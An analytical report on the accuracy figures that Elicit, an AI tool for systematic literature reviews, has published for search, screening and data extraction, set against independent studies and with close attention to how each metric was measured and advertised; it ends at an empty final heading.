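# Elicit's published accuracy figures for screening and data extraction

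## What Elicit does and which accuracy figures it has published

Elicit is an American company that sells AI software for finding and screening scientific papers, extracting data from them and writing reports on what they contain. The company grew out of Ought, a nonprofit research organisation. In September 2023, Ought's board announced that the nonprofit had sold its intellectual property to Elicit and moved most of its staff there, while keeping an equity stake (Ought, 2023). Elicit became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter commits it to a public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests. It gave that purpose as scaling up good reasoning with machine learning. It raised $9 million from investors at the same time.

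Most of Elicit's published accuracy figures are for Elicit Systematic Review, a product it launched in February 2025. A systematic review is a study that gathers, selects and summarises all the research on a question by a documented procedure. In its launch post, Elicit described reviews that start with up to 20,000 papers and end with 30 to 100, from which teams of three to five people extract data by hand. *Error rates of human reviewers during abstract screening in systematic reviews* (Wang, Nayfeh and colleagues, 2020) cites estimates of 0.9 minutes per reviewer to screen an abstract, 7 minutes to screen a full text and 53 minutes to extract the data from one paper. At that speed, two people who each screened all 20,000 abstracts would need 600 hours in total.

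### From question to report

The user begins with a research question of two or three sentences and can add eligibility criteria, such as which patients or study designs count. According to Elicit's help page, the work then runs through these steps:

- **Search.** The question goes in and a list of papers comes out. Elicit searches its own corpus of 138 million papers, the biomedical index PubMed and the trial register ClinicalTrials.gov. Semantic search looks for papers close in meaning to the question, while keyword search runs exact strings joined by AND, OR and NOT. Users can also upload papers they found elsewhere. Depending on the subscription, one review can hold between 5,000 and 40,000 papers.
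- **Abstract screening.** Elicit proposes criteria, which the user can edit, and judges every title and abstract against each of them. A paper that fails any one criterion drops out. The output is a shorter list, plus the rejected papers with the reason for each and the quotation behind it.
- **Full-text screening.** This optional step repeats the exercise on whole papers, for criteria that an abstract cannot settle. The workflow that Elicit launched in February 2025 went straight from abstracts to extraction.
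- **Data extraction.** The user defines columns, such as the number of participants, and tries them on a few papers first. Elicit fills in a table with a row for each paper, and a click on a cell brings up the supporting quotations.
- **Report.** Elicit writes a summary of the evidence. By default it draws on the 80 papers with the highest screening scores, and on the larger plans up to 200, so a paper can pass every screen in a big review and still not reach the report.

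### Four measures of a screen

A screening decision can turn out in four ways. The tool keeps a relevant paper (a true positive, TP) or an irrelevant one (a false positive, FP), or it rejects an irrelevant paper (a true negative, TN) or a relevant one (a false negative, FN). The usual measures are ratios of these counts:

- Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of relevant papers that the tool keeps: TP / (TP + FN).
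- Specificity is the share of irrelevant papers that it rejects: TN / (TN + FP).
- Precision, also called positive predictive value, is the share of the papers kept that are relevant: TP / (TP + FP).
- Overall accuracy is the share of all decisions that are right: (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + TN + FN).

A real case shows how far apart they can lie. Tang, Cappelleri and colleagues, in *Evaluating AI-Assisted Systematic Literature Review*, a conference abstract by staff of Elicit and the drug company Pfizer, tested Elicit's abstract screening on 931 relevant and 5,162 irrelevant papers. They published percentages, not counts, but only one set of whole numbers fits all the percentages:

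| | Relevant papers | Irrelevant papers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 902 | 385 | 1,287 |
| Rejected | 29 | 4,777 | 4,806 |
| Total | 931 | 5,162 | 6,093 |

Elicit kept 902 of the 931 papers that belonged in the review, a sensitivity of 96.9%. It excluded 4,777 of the 5,162 that did not belong, a specificity of 92.5%. Overall, it classified 5,679 of the 6,093 papers correctly, an accuracy of 93.2%. Precision was only 70.1%, because just 902 of the 1,287 papers it kept belonged in the review.

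Overall accuracy is the easiest of these measures to misread. On the same papers, a tool that rejected everything would be 84.7% accurate, with a specificity of 100% and a sensitivity of zero. A tool that kept everything would save no work, yet it would have a sensitivity of 100%, with a precision of 15.3%.

Precision also depends on the share of papers that are relevant, which was 15% in this test. In the 25 reviews that Wang and colleagues studied, about 5.5% of the papers found by the search ended up in the final review. At that rate, 1,000 papers would include 55 relevant ones. If Elicit's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, it would keep about 53 relevant papers and 71 irrelevant ones, a precision of roughly 43%.

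Raising a screen's sensitivity tends to lower its specificity. Elicit has a slider that makes the screen stricter or looser after it has run, and a looser setting keeps more relevant papers but also lets in more irrelevant ones. Reviewers usually accept that trade because an irrelevant paper takes only a few minutes to deal with at the next step, while a relevant paper wrongly rejected may never come up again. Elicit likewise calls recall (sensitivity) the most important metric for abstract screening, arguing that losing relevant papers biases the result.

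Elicit's figures for the other steps are less informative. It reports only recall for its search, so readers can't tell how many irrelevant papers the search also returns. In data extraction, "accuracy" instead means the share of answers that match those treated as correct. A single percentage doesn't distinguish wrong numbers from missing ones.

### The answers treated as correct

All of these measures require a reference standard, which is a set of agreed answers about which papers are relevant or what the right entry in a table is. For systematic reviews, these answers usually come from the decisions and data of human reviewers, who make mistakes.

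Wang and colleagues measured how often people make mistakes when screening abstracts, using the records of one American evidence-based practice centre. Two people had screened every abstract independently. The researchers compared each person's decisions with the list of studies finally included in the review and found a mismatch in 10.76% of cases. The rate varied from under 6% to over 21% between clinical areas. Not every mismatch was a mistake, since an abstract may omit the detail that later rules a paper out. However, the count misses papers that both people wrongly rejected, because those papers never reached the final list.

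In a randomised trial of abstract screening by Gartlehner and colleagues, people working alone missed 13% of the relevant studies on average, and pairs missed 3% (*Characteristics and recovery methods of studies falsely excluded during literature screening*). Elicit's own benchmark for a pair of human reviewers screening abstracts is similar, at 98% sensitivity and 69% specificity.

Human reviewers' mistakes can make a tool's score too low or too high. If the reviewers wrongly excluded a paper and the tool keeps it, the tool's score drops even though the tool was right. If the tool also excludes it, the error isn't counted and the score is higher than it should be. Human errors affect data extraction scores too. Elicit quotes a team at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, which found a case where a human extractor had failed to list all the countries named in a paper and the AI had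 listed them correctly. Human errors may therefore explain some of the gap between a tool's score and 100%, and the only way to find out how much is to recheck the disagreements.

Wang and colleagues conclude that a tool with an error rate like a person's is probably good enough to replace one of two reviewers when the other is human.

### The published figures

Elicit has published two main sets of accuracy figures. The first appeared in a post on 18 March 2025, a month after the product's launch. Elicit's staff tested screening against 58 published reviews and extraction against 128 vetted answers, using a large language model to judge whether each extracted answer was correct. The post also included a result from a customer, the German consulting firm VDI/VDE Innovation + Technik. The firm compared Elicit's extractions from 50 papers with its own manual work and, according to Elicit, counted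 1,502 correct and 9 incorrect.

Elicit published its second and current set of figures on 6 May 2026, when it announced a new version of the product built for PRISMA 2020, the standard guideline for reporting systematic reviews. Tang and colleagues give the same results to one decimal place. Four of the eight authors work for Pfizer and four for Elicit. Their reference standard was a collection of reviews from Cochrane, which is known for its systematic reviews of health care.

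In July 2026 Elicit added a result for search alone. The test used BioASQ, a public set of biomedical questions for which experts had selected papers sufficient to answer them.

| Published | Step | Measure | Figure | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Abstract screening | Sensitivity | 93.6% | Elicit |
| March 2025 | Abstract screening | Sensitivity, adjusted | about 96.4% | Elicit (an estimate) |
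| March 2025 | Abstract screening | Specificity | 62.8% | Elicit |
| March 2025 | Data extraction | Accuracy | 94% | Elicit |
| March 2025 | Data extraction | Accuracy | 99.4% | VDI/VDE, a customer |
| May 2026 | Search | Sensitivity | 95% | Elicit and Pfizer staff |
| May 2026 | Abstract screening | Sensitivity | 97% | Elicit and Pfizer staff |
| May 2026 | Abstract screening | Specificity | 93% | Elicit and Pfizer staff |
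| May 2026 | Full-text screening | Sensitivity | 99.5% | Elicit and Pfizer staff |
| May 2026 | Full-text screening | Specificity | 70% | Elicit and Pfizer staff |
| May 2026 | Data extraction | Accuracy | 96% | Elicit and Pfizer staff |
| July 2026 | Search (BioASQ) | Sensitivity, first 50 results | 60.3% | Elicit |
| July 2026 | Search (BioASQ) | Sensitivity, first 200 results | 70.8% | Elicit |

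Elicit calculated the adjusted sensitivity of 96.4% rather than measuring it with real users. It had traced about half of its wrongly rejected papers to faulty screening criteria, which the software had written. It reasoned that real users would check and correct the criteria before screening, and worked out the sensitivity on that basis.

The sets of figures come from different tests, so the rise in abstract-screening specificity from 62.8% to 93% does not cleanly measure how much the product improved, and the drop in the search figure from 95% to 60.3% does not mean that search got worse. The May announcement does not give precision, which the conference abstract reports as 70.1% for abstracts and 81.2% for full texts.

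### Where readers met them

In the summary at the top of its March 2025 post, Elicit wrote that it "correctly screens in 94% of papers" and extracts data with 94–99% accuracy. It sent the same summary to its users by newsletter. The 94% is a share of the relevant papers, not of all papers. The specificity, 62.8%, appeared further down the post.

Elicit's product page advertised the top figure in each range. The entry *Elicit Solutions* on Longterm Wiki, a third-party reference site, preserves part of the page as it stood on 20 March 2026. The page advertised "Up to 96.4% screening recall", which is the adjusted estimate rather than the measured 93.6%. For extraction it gave 94%, and "up to 99.4% in some cases", which is the customer's result. Longterm Wiki's own summary of the page omits "up to" and lists 96.4% as Elicit's claimed recall.

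By June 2026 the headline on Elicit's *Systematic Literature Reviews* page had become "Up to 99.5% screening recall", and it was still there on 30 November. That figure is for full-text screening, which a paper reaches only if it passes abstract screening, where sensitivity is 97%. The share of relevant papers that pass both screens therefore cannot exceed 97%.

The fullest account of the 2026 test seems to have been a blog post, "Evaluating Elicit's Systematic Literature Review Capabilities", also dated 6 May 2026. In June Elicit listed it under the name of Pradyumna Prasad, who co-wrote the conference abstract. The listing's one-line summary gave results for all four steps "across 994 Cochrane reviews", which is also easy to misread, because no step was tested on all 994. Tang and colleagues used 888 reviews to test search, 108 for abstract screening, 74 for full-text screening and 28 for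 extraction.

The post is missing from a 1 December 2026 copy of Elicit's list of feature posts, which still includes the 6 May product announcement and Elicit's other evaluation posts from 2025 and 2026. On 26 November, a web address worded like the post's title led to the text of the product announcement. In June, Elicit had invited readers of the announcement to look at its evaluation methodology and had said that the search figure came from 888 Cochrane reviews. In the November copy, Elicit had removed the invitation and the number of reviews but kept every percentage.

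Elicit gives no reason for the change on any of these pages, and the post may still exist at another address. For now, the only explanation to turn to for how the company arrived at its current figures is the conference abstract that Tang and colleagues prepared for the November 2026 Vienna meeting of ISPOR, a professional society for health economics. The abstract covers all four tests in a few hundred words.

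## How Elicit measured search and screening, and what others found

Elicit's two screening tests differ in where their papers and criteria came from, which explains part of the improvement between 2025 and 2026.

### The March 2025 screening test

Elicit started with 58 published systematic reviews, on subjects such as lithium for bipolar depression and music therapy for offenders in prison. It entered the main research question from each review into the product, which then generated screening criteria. Nobody corrected these criteria before the test.

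To score the results, Elicit needed papers whose relevance it already knew. It had a large language model read each review and list the papers the review had included. Elicit checked that every listed paper was in the review, but it did not look for papers the model had overlooked. It expected no bias from this, because the screening uses different technology from the model that made the lists. That seems reasonable, since an incomplete list would distort the result only if the overlooked papers were unusually hard or easy to screen.

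The irrelevant papers are a bigger problem. Elicit entered the same 58 questions into Consensus, another academic search engine, used a language model to remove any results that looked too relevant, and counted the rest as irrelevant. This step kept some eligible papers from being counted as irrelevant, but it also removed borderline papers, which a screening tool is most likely to get wrong, so it probably raised the specificity. But semantic search results tend to be closer to the question than results from the broad keyword searches reviewers usually run, which would lower the specificity. The 62.8% could therefore be too high or too low for a real review. Elicit doesn't say how many relevant or irrelevant papers it used, so readers can't work out a margin of error.

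The adjusted sensitivity of "~96.4%" does not quite match Elicit's explanation that faulty criteria caused half of its misses. Removing half of the misses would give 96.8%. The published figure implies that faulty criteria caused about 44% of them, so "half" was presumably rounded. The adjustment also assumes that users would notice and fix every faulty criterion, and that Elicit would then keep every paper affected. If users' fixes recovered only half of those papers, sensitivity would be about 95%.

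### The 2026 comparison with Cochrane reviews

Tang and colleagues, the joint team from Pfizer and Elicit, drew on open-access Cochrane reviews from 12 medical subject areas. They tested each step separately, on very different numbers of reviews:

| Step | Reviews | Papers | Average per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 888 | 7,532 included studies | 8 |
| Abstract screening | 108 | 931 relevant, 5,162 irrelevant | 56 |
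| Full-text screening | 74 | 377 | 5 |

**Search.** The team used each review's title as a semantic search and checked how many of the review's included studies came back. On average the search found 95.0% of them, and for most reviews it found them all. The team counted only studies with a working DOI, the permanent code that publishers assign to a paper. Older trials and unpublished reports often have no DOI and are hard to find, so leaving them out probably raised the result. The average also gives a review with two studies as much weight as one with fifty. Most importantly, the team does not say how many results it counted for each search. Finding 95% of the studies in the first 500 results would be far more useful than in the first 10,000, because somebody has to screen whatever the search returns.

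To test abstract screening in 2026, the team rebuilt searches of MEDLINE, the main American database of medical papers, to produce a set of candidates. Elicit then judged these against each review's own eligibility criteria. In 2025, the software wrote the criteria and got some of them wrong, so the 2026 sensitivity of 96.9% is best compared with the adjusted 2025 figure of 96.4%, a rise of only 0.5 percentage points.

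Specificity rose much more, from 62.8% to 92.5%. Some of that increase may also come from the test, because a MEDLINE search typically returns many papers that are plainly off topic, and these are easier to reject than papers a semantic search has already matched to the question.

The sets of papers were also small, with 56 candidates per review. Two Cochrane reviews that Lau and Golder (2025) used for their own test, in *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses*, had 347 and 6,308 records. Tang and colleagues do not explain how they arrived at so few.

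**Full-text screening.** The published rates for this step fit only one set of counts:

| | Eligible papers | Ineligible papers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 212 | 49 | 261 |
| Rejected | 1 | 115 | 116 |
| Total | 213 | 164 | 377 |

Elicit missed one of 213 eligible papers, so its sensitivity was 99.5%. The 95% confidence interval is wide for such a high figure, from about 97.4% to almost 100%, and would be wider still if it allowed for similarities between papers from the same review. Elicit also kept 49 of the 164 ineligible papers, which brought its overall accuracy to 86.7%. The "99% full-text screening" figure that Elicit advertised was its sensitivity.

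Of the 261 papers that Elicit kept in this test, 49 (nearly one in five) were ineligible. Such errors matter more here than at the abstract stage because the next step after full-text screening is data extraction, which takes a person about 53 minutes per paper by the estimate that Wang and colleagues cite. Unless somebody notices the mistake during extraction, the ineligible study ends up in the review.

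Tang and colleagues also scored each criterion separately, and Elicit was right 94.8% of the time. Accuracy for whole papers is lower because a paper has to meet several criteria, and Elicit can misjudge any of them.

Both screening results are also open to doubt because Cochrane reviews are public and list the studies they include, so a language model may have seen the right answers during training. Lau and Golder chose very recent reviews to avoid this problem, but Tang and colleagues do not give the dates of theirs.

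### The comparison with two human reviewers

In May 2026 Elicit compared its abstract screening with a benchmark of 98% sensitivity and 69% specificity for pairs of human reviewers, and concluded that the software "on its own approaches the accuracy of two human reviewers". Elicit did not name a source for the benchmark. The figures almost certainly come from a 2020 randomised trial by Gartlehner, Affengruber and colleagues, *Single-reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent of relevant studies*, which reported 97.5% sensitivity and 68.7% specificity for pairs.

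The people in that trial were volunteers on Cochrane Crowd, a website where members of the public help sort medical research. After a training exercise, 280 of them screened about 100 abstracts each, on either a drug treatment or a public health topic. The 2,000 abstracts came from two published reviews, whose decisions served as the reference standard. A volunteer working alone had a sensitivity of 86.6% and a specificity of 79.2%.

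Pairs missed fewer relevant papers than individuals but let in more irrelevant ones, as expected if a pair keeps every paper that either member wants to keep. In many reviews, the two people discuss their disagreements and drop some of those papers, so a specificity of 69% may be low for an experienced team.

To see what all these rates would mean in practice, take a search that returns 5,000 abstracts, of which 100 are relevant:

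| Screened by | Relevant papers missed | Irrelevant papers kept | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elicit, March 2025 rates | 6 | 1,823 | 5% |
| Elicit, 2026 rates | 3 | 368 | 21% |
| One volunteer | 13 | 1,019 | 8% |
| Two volunteers | 2 or 3 | 1,534 | 6% |

At the 2026 rates, Elicit's precision in this example is far below the 70.1% that Tang and colleagues report, because only 2% of the papers here are relevant, compared with 15% in their test. The reviewers would still have 1,455 fewer irrelevant full texts to read than at the 2025 rates. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate of seven minutes per full text, so this would save one person about 170 hours.

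The table isn't a fair comparison of Elicit and the volunteers, because they screened different abstracts. The volunteers worked on two reviews and Elicit on 108 others. Elicit's figures show about the same sensitivity as a pair of volunteers and a much better rate of rejecting irrelevant papers, but nobody knows how the volunteers would have done on Elicit's set.

*Text mining to support abstract screening for knowledge syntheses* summarises three earlier studies of human screening, in which individuals had sensitivities of 47% to 90%, while pairs missed 0% to 1% of eligible studies. Elicit's miss rate of 3.1% is close to that of the Cochrane Crowd pairs but at least three times as high as that of the pairs in these studies. "Approaches" is therefore a fair description of Elicit's sensitivity relative to pairs of trained volunteers, but has less support relative to pairs of experienced reviewers.

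Human mistakes in the Cochrane reviews may also have affected Elicit's score. Elicit strongly recommends that customers who run their own tests check who is right whenever the software and the human reviewers disagree. Tang and colleagues report no such check on the 29 relevant papers that Elicit rejected or the 385 irrelevant ones that it kept.

### What independent researchers found when they searched with Elicit

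Lau and Golder, of Hull York Medical School and the University of York, tried to reproduce four finished reviews with Elicit in February and March 2025. Two were Cochrane reviews, one on drugs for women in fertility treatment and one on breast reconstruction. Golder was an author of the other two: an umbrella review (a review of other reviews) on the harms of vaping and a scoping review (a survey of what research exists) on the cost-effectiveness of programmes to increase physical activity.

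They used the systematic review feature of Elicit's paid product. They entered each review's question, and Elicit selected the 500 papers it ranked most relevant. They then corrected Elicit's generated criteria to match the original review and had Elicit screen the 500 papers.

Elicit found 39.5% of the eligible studies on average, ranging from 25.5% for physical activity to 69.2% for fertility treatment. The original searches found 94.5%. The preprint, *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Systematic Reviews*, gave an average of 37.9% for Elicit. The published figure is higher because it counts four eligible breast reconstruction studies that Elicit found and the original review missed.

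The 39.5% should not be set directly against Elicit's 95%, because it combines search and screening. Lau and Golder's counts make it possible to separate the two:

| Review | Papers in the original review | Found by Elicit's search | Kept by Elicit's screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaping | 56 | 25 | 14 |
| Physical activity | 50 | 23 | 12 |
| Fertility treatment | 48 | 36 | 32 |
| Breast reconstruction | 41 | 20 | 12 |
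| Total | 195 | 104 | 70 |

The search alone found 104 of the 195 papers (53%). For the two Cochrane reviews, which are closest to the material in Elicit's own test, it found 56 of 89 (63%), still far below 95%.

An earlier test by Bernard, Sagawa and colleagues (2025), reported in *Using artificial intelligence for systematic review*, had an even lower result. It compared Elicit with a finished umbrella review. According to Lau and Golder, Elicit found only 3 of the 17 included studies, plus 3 eligible studies the review had missed. Bernard and colleagues ran their search in April 2023, almost two years before Elicit launched its systematic review product, so their result is weak evidence of how the current product performs.

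Several things could explain the gap between 53% and 95%:

- **The number of results.** Lau and Golder could look only at the first 500. Tang and colleagues give no limit, and the product could gather up to 40,000 papers by the time Elicit published their results. In Elicit's July 2026 test on biomedical questions, average recall rose from 39.0% in the first 10 results to 70.8% in the first 200. Elicit did better than the five other search systems in that test at every depth for which it had their results, but it still missed almost 30% of the papers.
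- **The missing papers.** Tang and colleagues left out studies without a DOI, while Lau and Golder counted everything. This probably explains only a little. Of the 91 papers that Elicit's search missed in their test, 76 were in Semantic Scholar, the database that they say Elicit searched. Leaving out the other 15 would raise recall only from 53% to 58%.
- **The wording of the query.** A Cochrane title is short and names the treatment and the patients. Lau and Golder's query for the physical activity review was a long sentence about who might fund the programmes, where and since when. But their query for breast reconstruction was close to the review's title with a list of outcomes added, and that search found only about half of the papers.
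- **The version of the product.** More than a year passed between Lau and Golder's searches and Elicit's announcement of the 95%, and the company changed its search in that time.

The number of results and the newer version seem the most likely main causes, but readers can't tell from the published figures how much each contributed. They could compare the two tests much more directly if Tang and colleagues published the recall at 500 results.

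Lau and Golder also found that Elicit's search turned up 11 eligible studies that the original reviews had missed, including four fertility trials that neither MEDLINE nor Embase, another large medical database, had indexed. They recommend Elicit as a supplement to traditional searching, and the company's own advice is similar. In its May 2026 announcement, Elicit acknowledged that semantic search is less transparent and reproducible than keyword search, and suggested starting with several keyword searches and then adding a semantic one to catch what they missed.

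### Independent evidence on screening

No independent study seems to have tested Elicit's screening on its own with a fixed set of papers. The closest evidence is in the last column of the table above: Elicit's screening kept 70 of the 104 relevant papers that the search found, a sensitivity of 67%. In the same weeks, the company was reporting 93.6%, or about 96.4% with corrected criteria. Lau and Golder had also corrected their criteria.

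Four reviews are a small sample, and the results varied widely. Elicit kept 89% of the relevant papers on fertility treatment but only 52% of those on physical activity. Lau and Golder suggest that drug reviews have clearer criteria than public health reviews.

The screen was also strict. It rejected about 94% of the irrelevant papers among the 2,000 that the four searches returned, assuming that every paper Lau and Golder did not identify as eligible was irrelevant. In Elicit's own test that month, the screen rejected 62.8% of irrelevant papers. Elicit scored each paper and set the cut-off automatically, and a lower cut-off would probably have kept some of the 34 relevant papers that it rejected.

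Many of the reasons Elicit gave for those rejections concerned unclear details, such as "uncertainty regarding specific age range" or whether a study took place in the UK. People who screen abstracts normally keep a paper in such cases and decide after reading the full text. The version of Elicit that Lau and Golder used had no full-text screening step, so a paper rejected for a vague abstract stayed excluded unless the user overruled the decision.

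Some of the errors were unrelated to the cut-off. Elicit kept nine physical activity papers from before 2015, although the criteria explicitly required a later date. It scored two copies of the same paper differently, keeping one and rejecting the other. In the breast reconstruction review, it rejected a paper that met all the criteria and scored 4.8, but kept several others with the same score.

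Elicit has since released new screening models, and these results may not apply to them. In a newer study, *Evaluating AI-Assisted Literature Review Platforms at Task-Level Against Human-Led Baselines*, Pandey, Sood and colleagues (2026) at the drug company AstraZeneca and its rare-disease division compared ten commercial platforms with three reviews done by people. Sensitivity ranged from 46% to 100% for abstracts and from 47% to 98% for full texts, and low specificity meant that people had to check the results before using them. The published abstract does not name the platforms, so it is unclear whether Elicit was among them.

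## How Elicit measured data extraction, and what others found

Elicit's three published accuracy figures for data extraction are 94%, 96% and 99.4%, while independent researchers' results range from 51% to 92%. Much of the difference comes from which facts each team asked for and how it scored answers that were right but incomplete.

### The 94% figure and the LLM judge

Elicit's staff started with 128 vetted answers to preset questions, such as "Participant count" or "Study design", about particular papers. Elicit's software answered the same questions, and a large language model (the "LLM judge") compared its answers with the vetted ones. The judge also received the full text of each paper, because Elicit had found its verdicts more trustworthy with both the paper and the vetted answer than with either alone. The judge passed 94% of the software's answers.

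*Trust at scale*, Elicit's July 2024 post about its evaluation methods, gives the example of a trial of ashwagandha, a plant used in herbal medicine. The question is what the intervention was. The vetted answer is an ashwagandha extract with 21 mg of withanolide glycosides daily for 8 weeks. Elicit's answer gives the same substance, dose and duration, but adds "Shoden beads" and says the dose came as two tablets of 10.5 mg. A program that looked for identical wording would mark this wrong, so Elicit asks the judge whether the core meaning is the same, and the answer passes.

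The score depends on how lenient the judge's instructions are. For an age or a duration, Elicit told the judge to check that the meaning was the same. For a question like "Summary of introduction", it used a more lenient prompt because many answers could be acceptable. Elicit does not say how many of the 128 questions were of each kind.

To find out how far it can trust a judge, Elicit has people score some of the same answers and counts how often they agree with it. In its March 2025 post, Elicit put the agreement at 89%, without describing the sample. Suppose that the 89% also holds for the 128 answers and that the people were always right. Out of every 100 answers, the judge passed 94 and failed 6, and 11 of those verdicts were wrong. The extremes are:

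- The judge passed 11 wrong answers and made no other mistakes. The number of right answers is 94 − 11 = 83.
- The judge failed 6 right answers and passed 5 wrong ones. The number of right answers is 94 − 5 + 6 = 95.

True accuracy would therefore be between 83% and 95%. The published 94% would be right only if nearly all the answers the judge failed were correct. If half of them were correct, accuracy would be 89%.

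The 89% may not carry over, because a judge's ratings probably match people's more often for participant counts than for summaries, and Elicit may have changed the judge after measuring it. In July 2024 Elicit was still using older versions of GPT-4 to score extraction, partly because a new judge would have needed another round of manual checks.

The sample is also small. If each answer either passed or failed, 94% means that 120 of 128 passed, and the 95% confidence interval is about 88% to 97%. That interval doesn't account for the judge's mistakes.

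Elicit may also have adjusted its software to do well on this test. In 2024 it described agreement with its collection of vetted answers as its main accuracy metric and the one it worked on most, and the 128 answers presumably come from that collection. Software that a company keeps adjusting to do better on one set of questions will usually do somewhat worse on others. However, Elicit recommends building such tests from cases where the software had gone wrong, which would make them harder than average.

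### The 99.4% figure

VDI/VDE, the German consulting firm, counted 9 errors in 1,511 extractions, or about 30 extractions for each of its 50 papers. With so many extractions, chance affects the error rate much less than the scoring rule does, but Elicit's case study includes neither the rule nor a list of the variables. It reports answers only as correct or incorrect, so readers can't tell how the firm scored blanks or answers that were right but incomplete.

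The firm compared Elicit with its own manual extraction, which makes the result surprisingly high. Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues (2025), in *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction*, cite research that found an error rate of more than 15% when one person extracts data alone. If the firm's staff had made mistakes at even a tenth of that rate, those mistakes alone should have produced about 23 mismatches. The facts may have been very simple, or the firm may have counted Elicit's answer as correct when the software was right and the person was wrong. One of the firm's consultants told Elicit that some of the software's answers were more comprehensive than the manual ones, so someone evidently reviewed the differences.

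### The CSIRO study

In its March 2025 post, Elicit also cited a preprint by the team at CSIRO. It reported that the software had almost no false negatives, "meaning it did not miss any key information", but gave no false positive rate.

In *Evaluating generative AI for qualitative data extraction in community-based fisheries management literature*, Spillias, Ollerhead and colleagues (2025) tested Elicit on 33 papers about fisheries managed by local communities. Human readers looked for answers to 11 questions in each paper, for a total of 363 paper-question pairs. They found an answer for 74% of the pairs and nothing relevant for the rest. The team ran Elicit on the same papers on 29 January 2024, in its "high-accuracy" mode.

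Elicit returned an answer for every pair but one. A false negative here meant a blank where a person had found an answer, so there were almost none. But Elicit also answered practically every question that the human readers considered unanswerable, and these false positives made up 27% of all pairs. Any tool that never leaves a blank will have no false negatives. The low rate also doesn't support Elicit's claim about key information, because an answer that left out half of the relevant facts still counted as an answer.

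One question was how the community in Roviana Lagoon, Solomon Islands, monitored its fishery. The human reader found no answer in the paper. Elicit listed interviews, historical aerial photographs and satellite images, which sound like the researchers' methods rather than the fishers'. Spillias and colleagues present this as an example of the software misinterpreting a question and giving a convincing answer.

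Some of the false positives may have been correct, since people also overlook things. The team rechecked 56 responses from Elicit and from two set-ups of the language model GPT-4 Turbo it also tested. Of these, 28 were appropriate and often more detailed than the human response, 7 clearly resulted from misreading the question, and 21 were true but too general. Invention was rare, since only one of the supporting passages quoted by the three tools was missing from its paper.

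The evaluators also rated Elicit's answers above those of both GPT-4 Turbo set-ups, although they knew which answers came from software. Elicit's answers averaged 306 words, compared with 85 for the human readers, so reviewers would have a lot of text to check. Spillias and colleagues consider false negatives more harmful than false positives because reviewers can remove false positives later. They conclude that such tools can help with extraction but aren't reliable enough to do it without people.

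### The 2026 figure

To compare Elicit with Cochrane reviews, Tang and colleagues took the tables of included studies from 28 reviews and reconstructed the questions behind the entries. Elicit's answers matched the entries in 95.6% of 319 tasks. If every task was scored as either right or wrong, Elicit got 305 right and 14 wrong, and the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy is about 93% to 97%.

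The questions covered methods, participants and interventions, but not outcomes or effect sizes, the numbers that a meta-analysis combines into an overall result. Elicit states this limit whenever it gives the figure in its May 2026 announcement. But it does so under the heading "Human-level extraction", even though no people extracted data for comparison in this test.

Tang and colleagues don't report who or what scored the answers, or how they treated incomplete ones. Because they derived their questions from finished tables, nearly all of the questions presumably had an answer in the paper. Such a test would not show whether Elicit also gives an answer when the paper doesn't contain one.

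A review with 50 included papers and 15 columns has 750 cells to fill. At 95.6% accuracy, about 33 of them would be wrong. If the errors fell at random, only about half of the papers would have no errors in their row. The reviewers wouldn't know which cells were wrong, so they would have to check all 750.

### What independent researchers found when they extracted data with Elicit

The best independent result comes from Helms Andersen and colleagues at a diabetes centre in Copenhagen. They used Elicit to extract participant characteristics, study design and a review-specific variable from 30 articles in three finished reviews. Two people had already extracted the same data independently. The researchers refined their prompts on five sample articles, then ran Elicit in high-accuracy mode on 5 July 2024.

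The researchers reported 92% for both precision and recall. Both figures come from 83 correct extractions out of 90, and they are equal because Elicit never returned a blank. Three of the 83 lacked one data point, but the researchers counted them as correct because a human reviewer would already have it. All 60 extractions of participants and study design counted as correct, but only 23 of the 30 review-specific ones did (77%). Four of the 90 contained what the researchers call confabulations, such as a number that appears nowhere in the article. ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, did about as well, with 91% precision and 89% recall. Every question had an answer, so this study also could not detect the problem that the CSIRO team found.

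Hilkenmeier, Pelzer and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the AI Tool "Elicit" as a Semi-Automated Second Reviewer*, compared Elicit with a human reviewer on 602 data points from 43 studies of psychological factors in skin disease. They scored both against answers they had settled by consensus. Elicit was right in 81.4% of cases and the human reviewer in 86.7%, which the researchers reported was not a statistically significant difference. A simple test that treated all 602 data points as independent would find the difference significant (p of about 0.01), so they presumably used a stricter method. The lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the two are equally accurate.

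Hilkenmeier and colleagues found that whenever Elicit and the person extracted the same information, it was correct. Elicit made 112 errors and the person made 80. Depending on how many of those errors fell on the same data points, the two disagreed on between 112 and 192 of the 602. A third reviewer could have resolved those disagreements without checking the rest. Hilkenmeier and colleagues therefore propose using Elicit as a second reviewer, and Helms Andersen and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement, with a person extracting first.

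Two other studies had much lower results. Bianchi, Hirt and colleagues (2025), in *Data Extractions Using a Large Language Model (Elicit) and Human Reviewers*, ran 20 randomised trials through Elicit in August and September 2024. They compared its output with summaries on a German-language website for nurses, where one trained researcher extracts the data and another checks it. They recorded whether Elicit gave more correct information than the website, the same, only part of it, or something different or wrong. Here are their counts, with the first two categories combined:

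| Variable | Same or more | Only partly equal | Different or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study design | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Study objectives | 12 | 8 | 0 |
| Outcome measured | 12 | 8 | 0 |
| Participant count | 12 | 7 | 1 |
| Sample characteristics | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Interventions | 3 | 14 | 3 |
| Intervention effects | 1 | 19 | 0 |
| Total | 70 | 64 | 6 |

Overall, 45.7% of Elicit's extractions only partly matched the human ones, meaning that they missed some important data. For intervention effects, which record what difference the treatment made, 95% only partly matched.

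Meliante, Coco and colleagues (2025) reported the lowest accuracy, in *Evaluation of AI Tools Versus the PRISMA Method for Literature Search*. They uploaded the papers from four glaucoma reviews and asked Elicit to recreate the reviews' tables. Of 1,274 responses, 655 were accurate (51.4%), 175 were correct but lacked necessary details, 285 were missing and 159 were incorrect. ChatPDF, a tool for asking questions about a single document, was 60.3% accurate. The researchers date their work to 15 February 2023. If that date applies to the extraction, which isn't clear, they tested Elicit while it was still part of Ought.

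### Why the results differ

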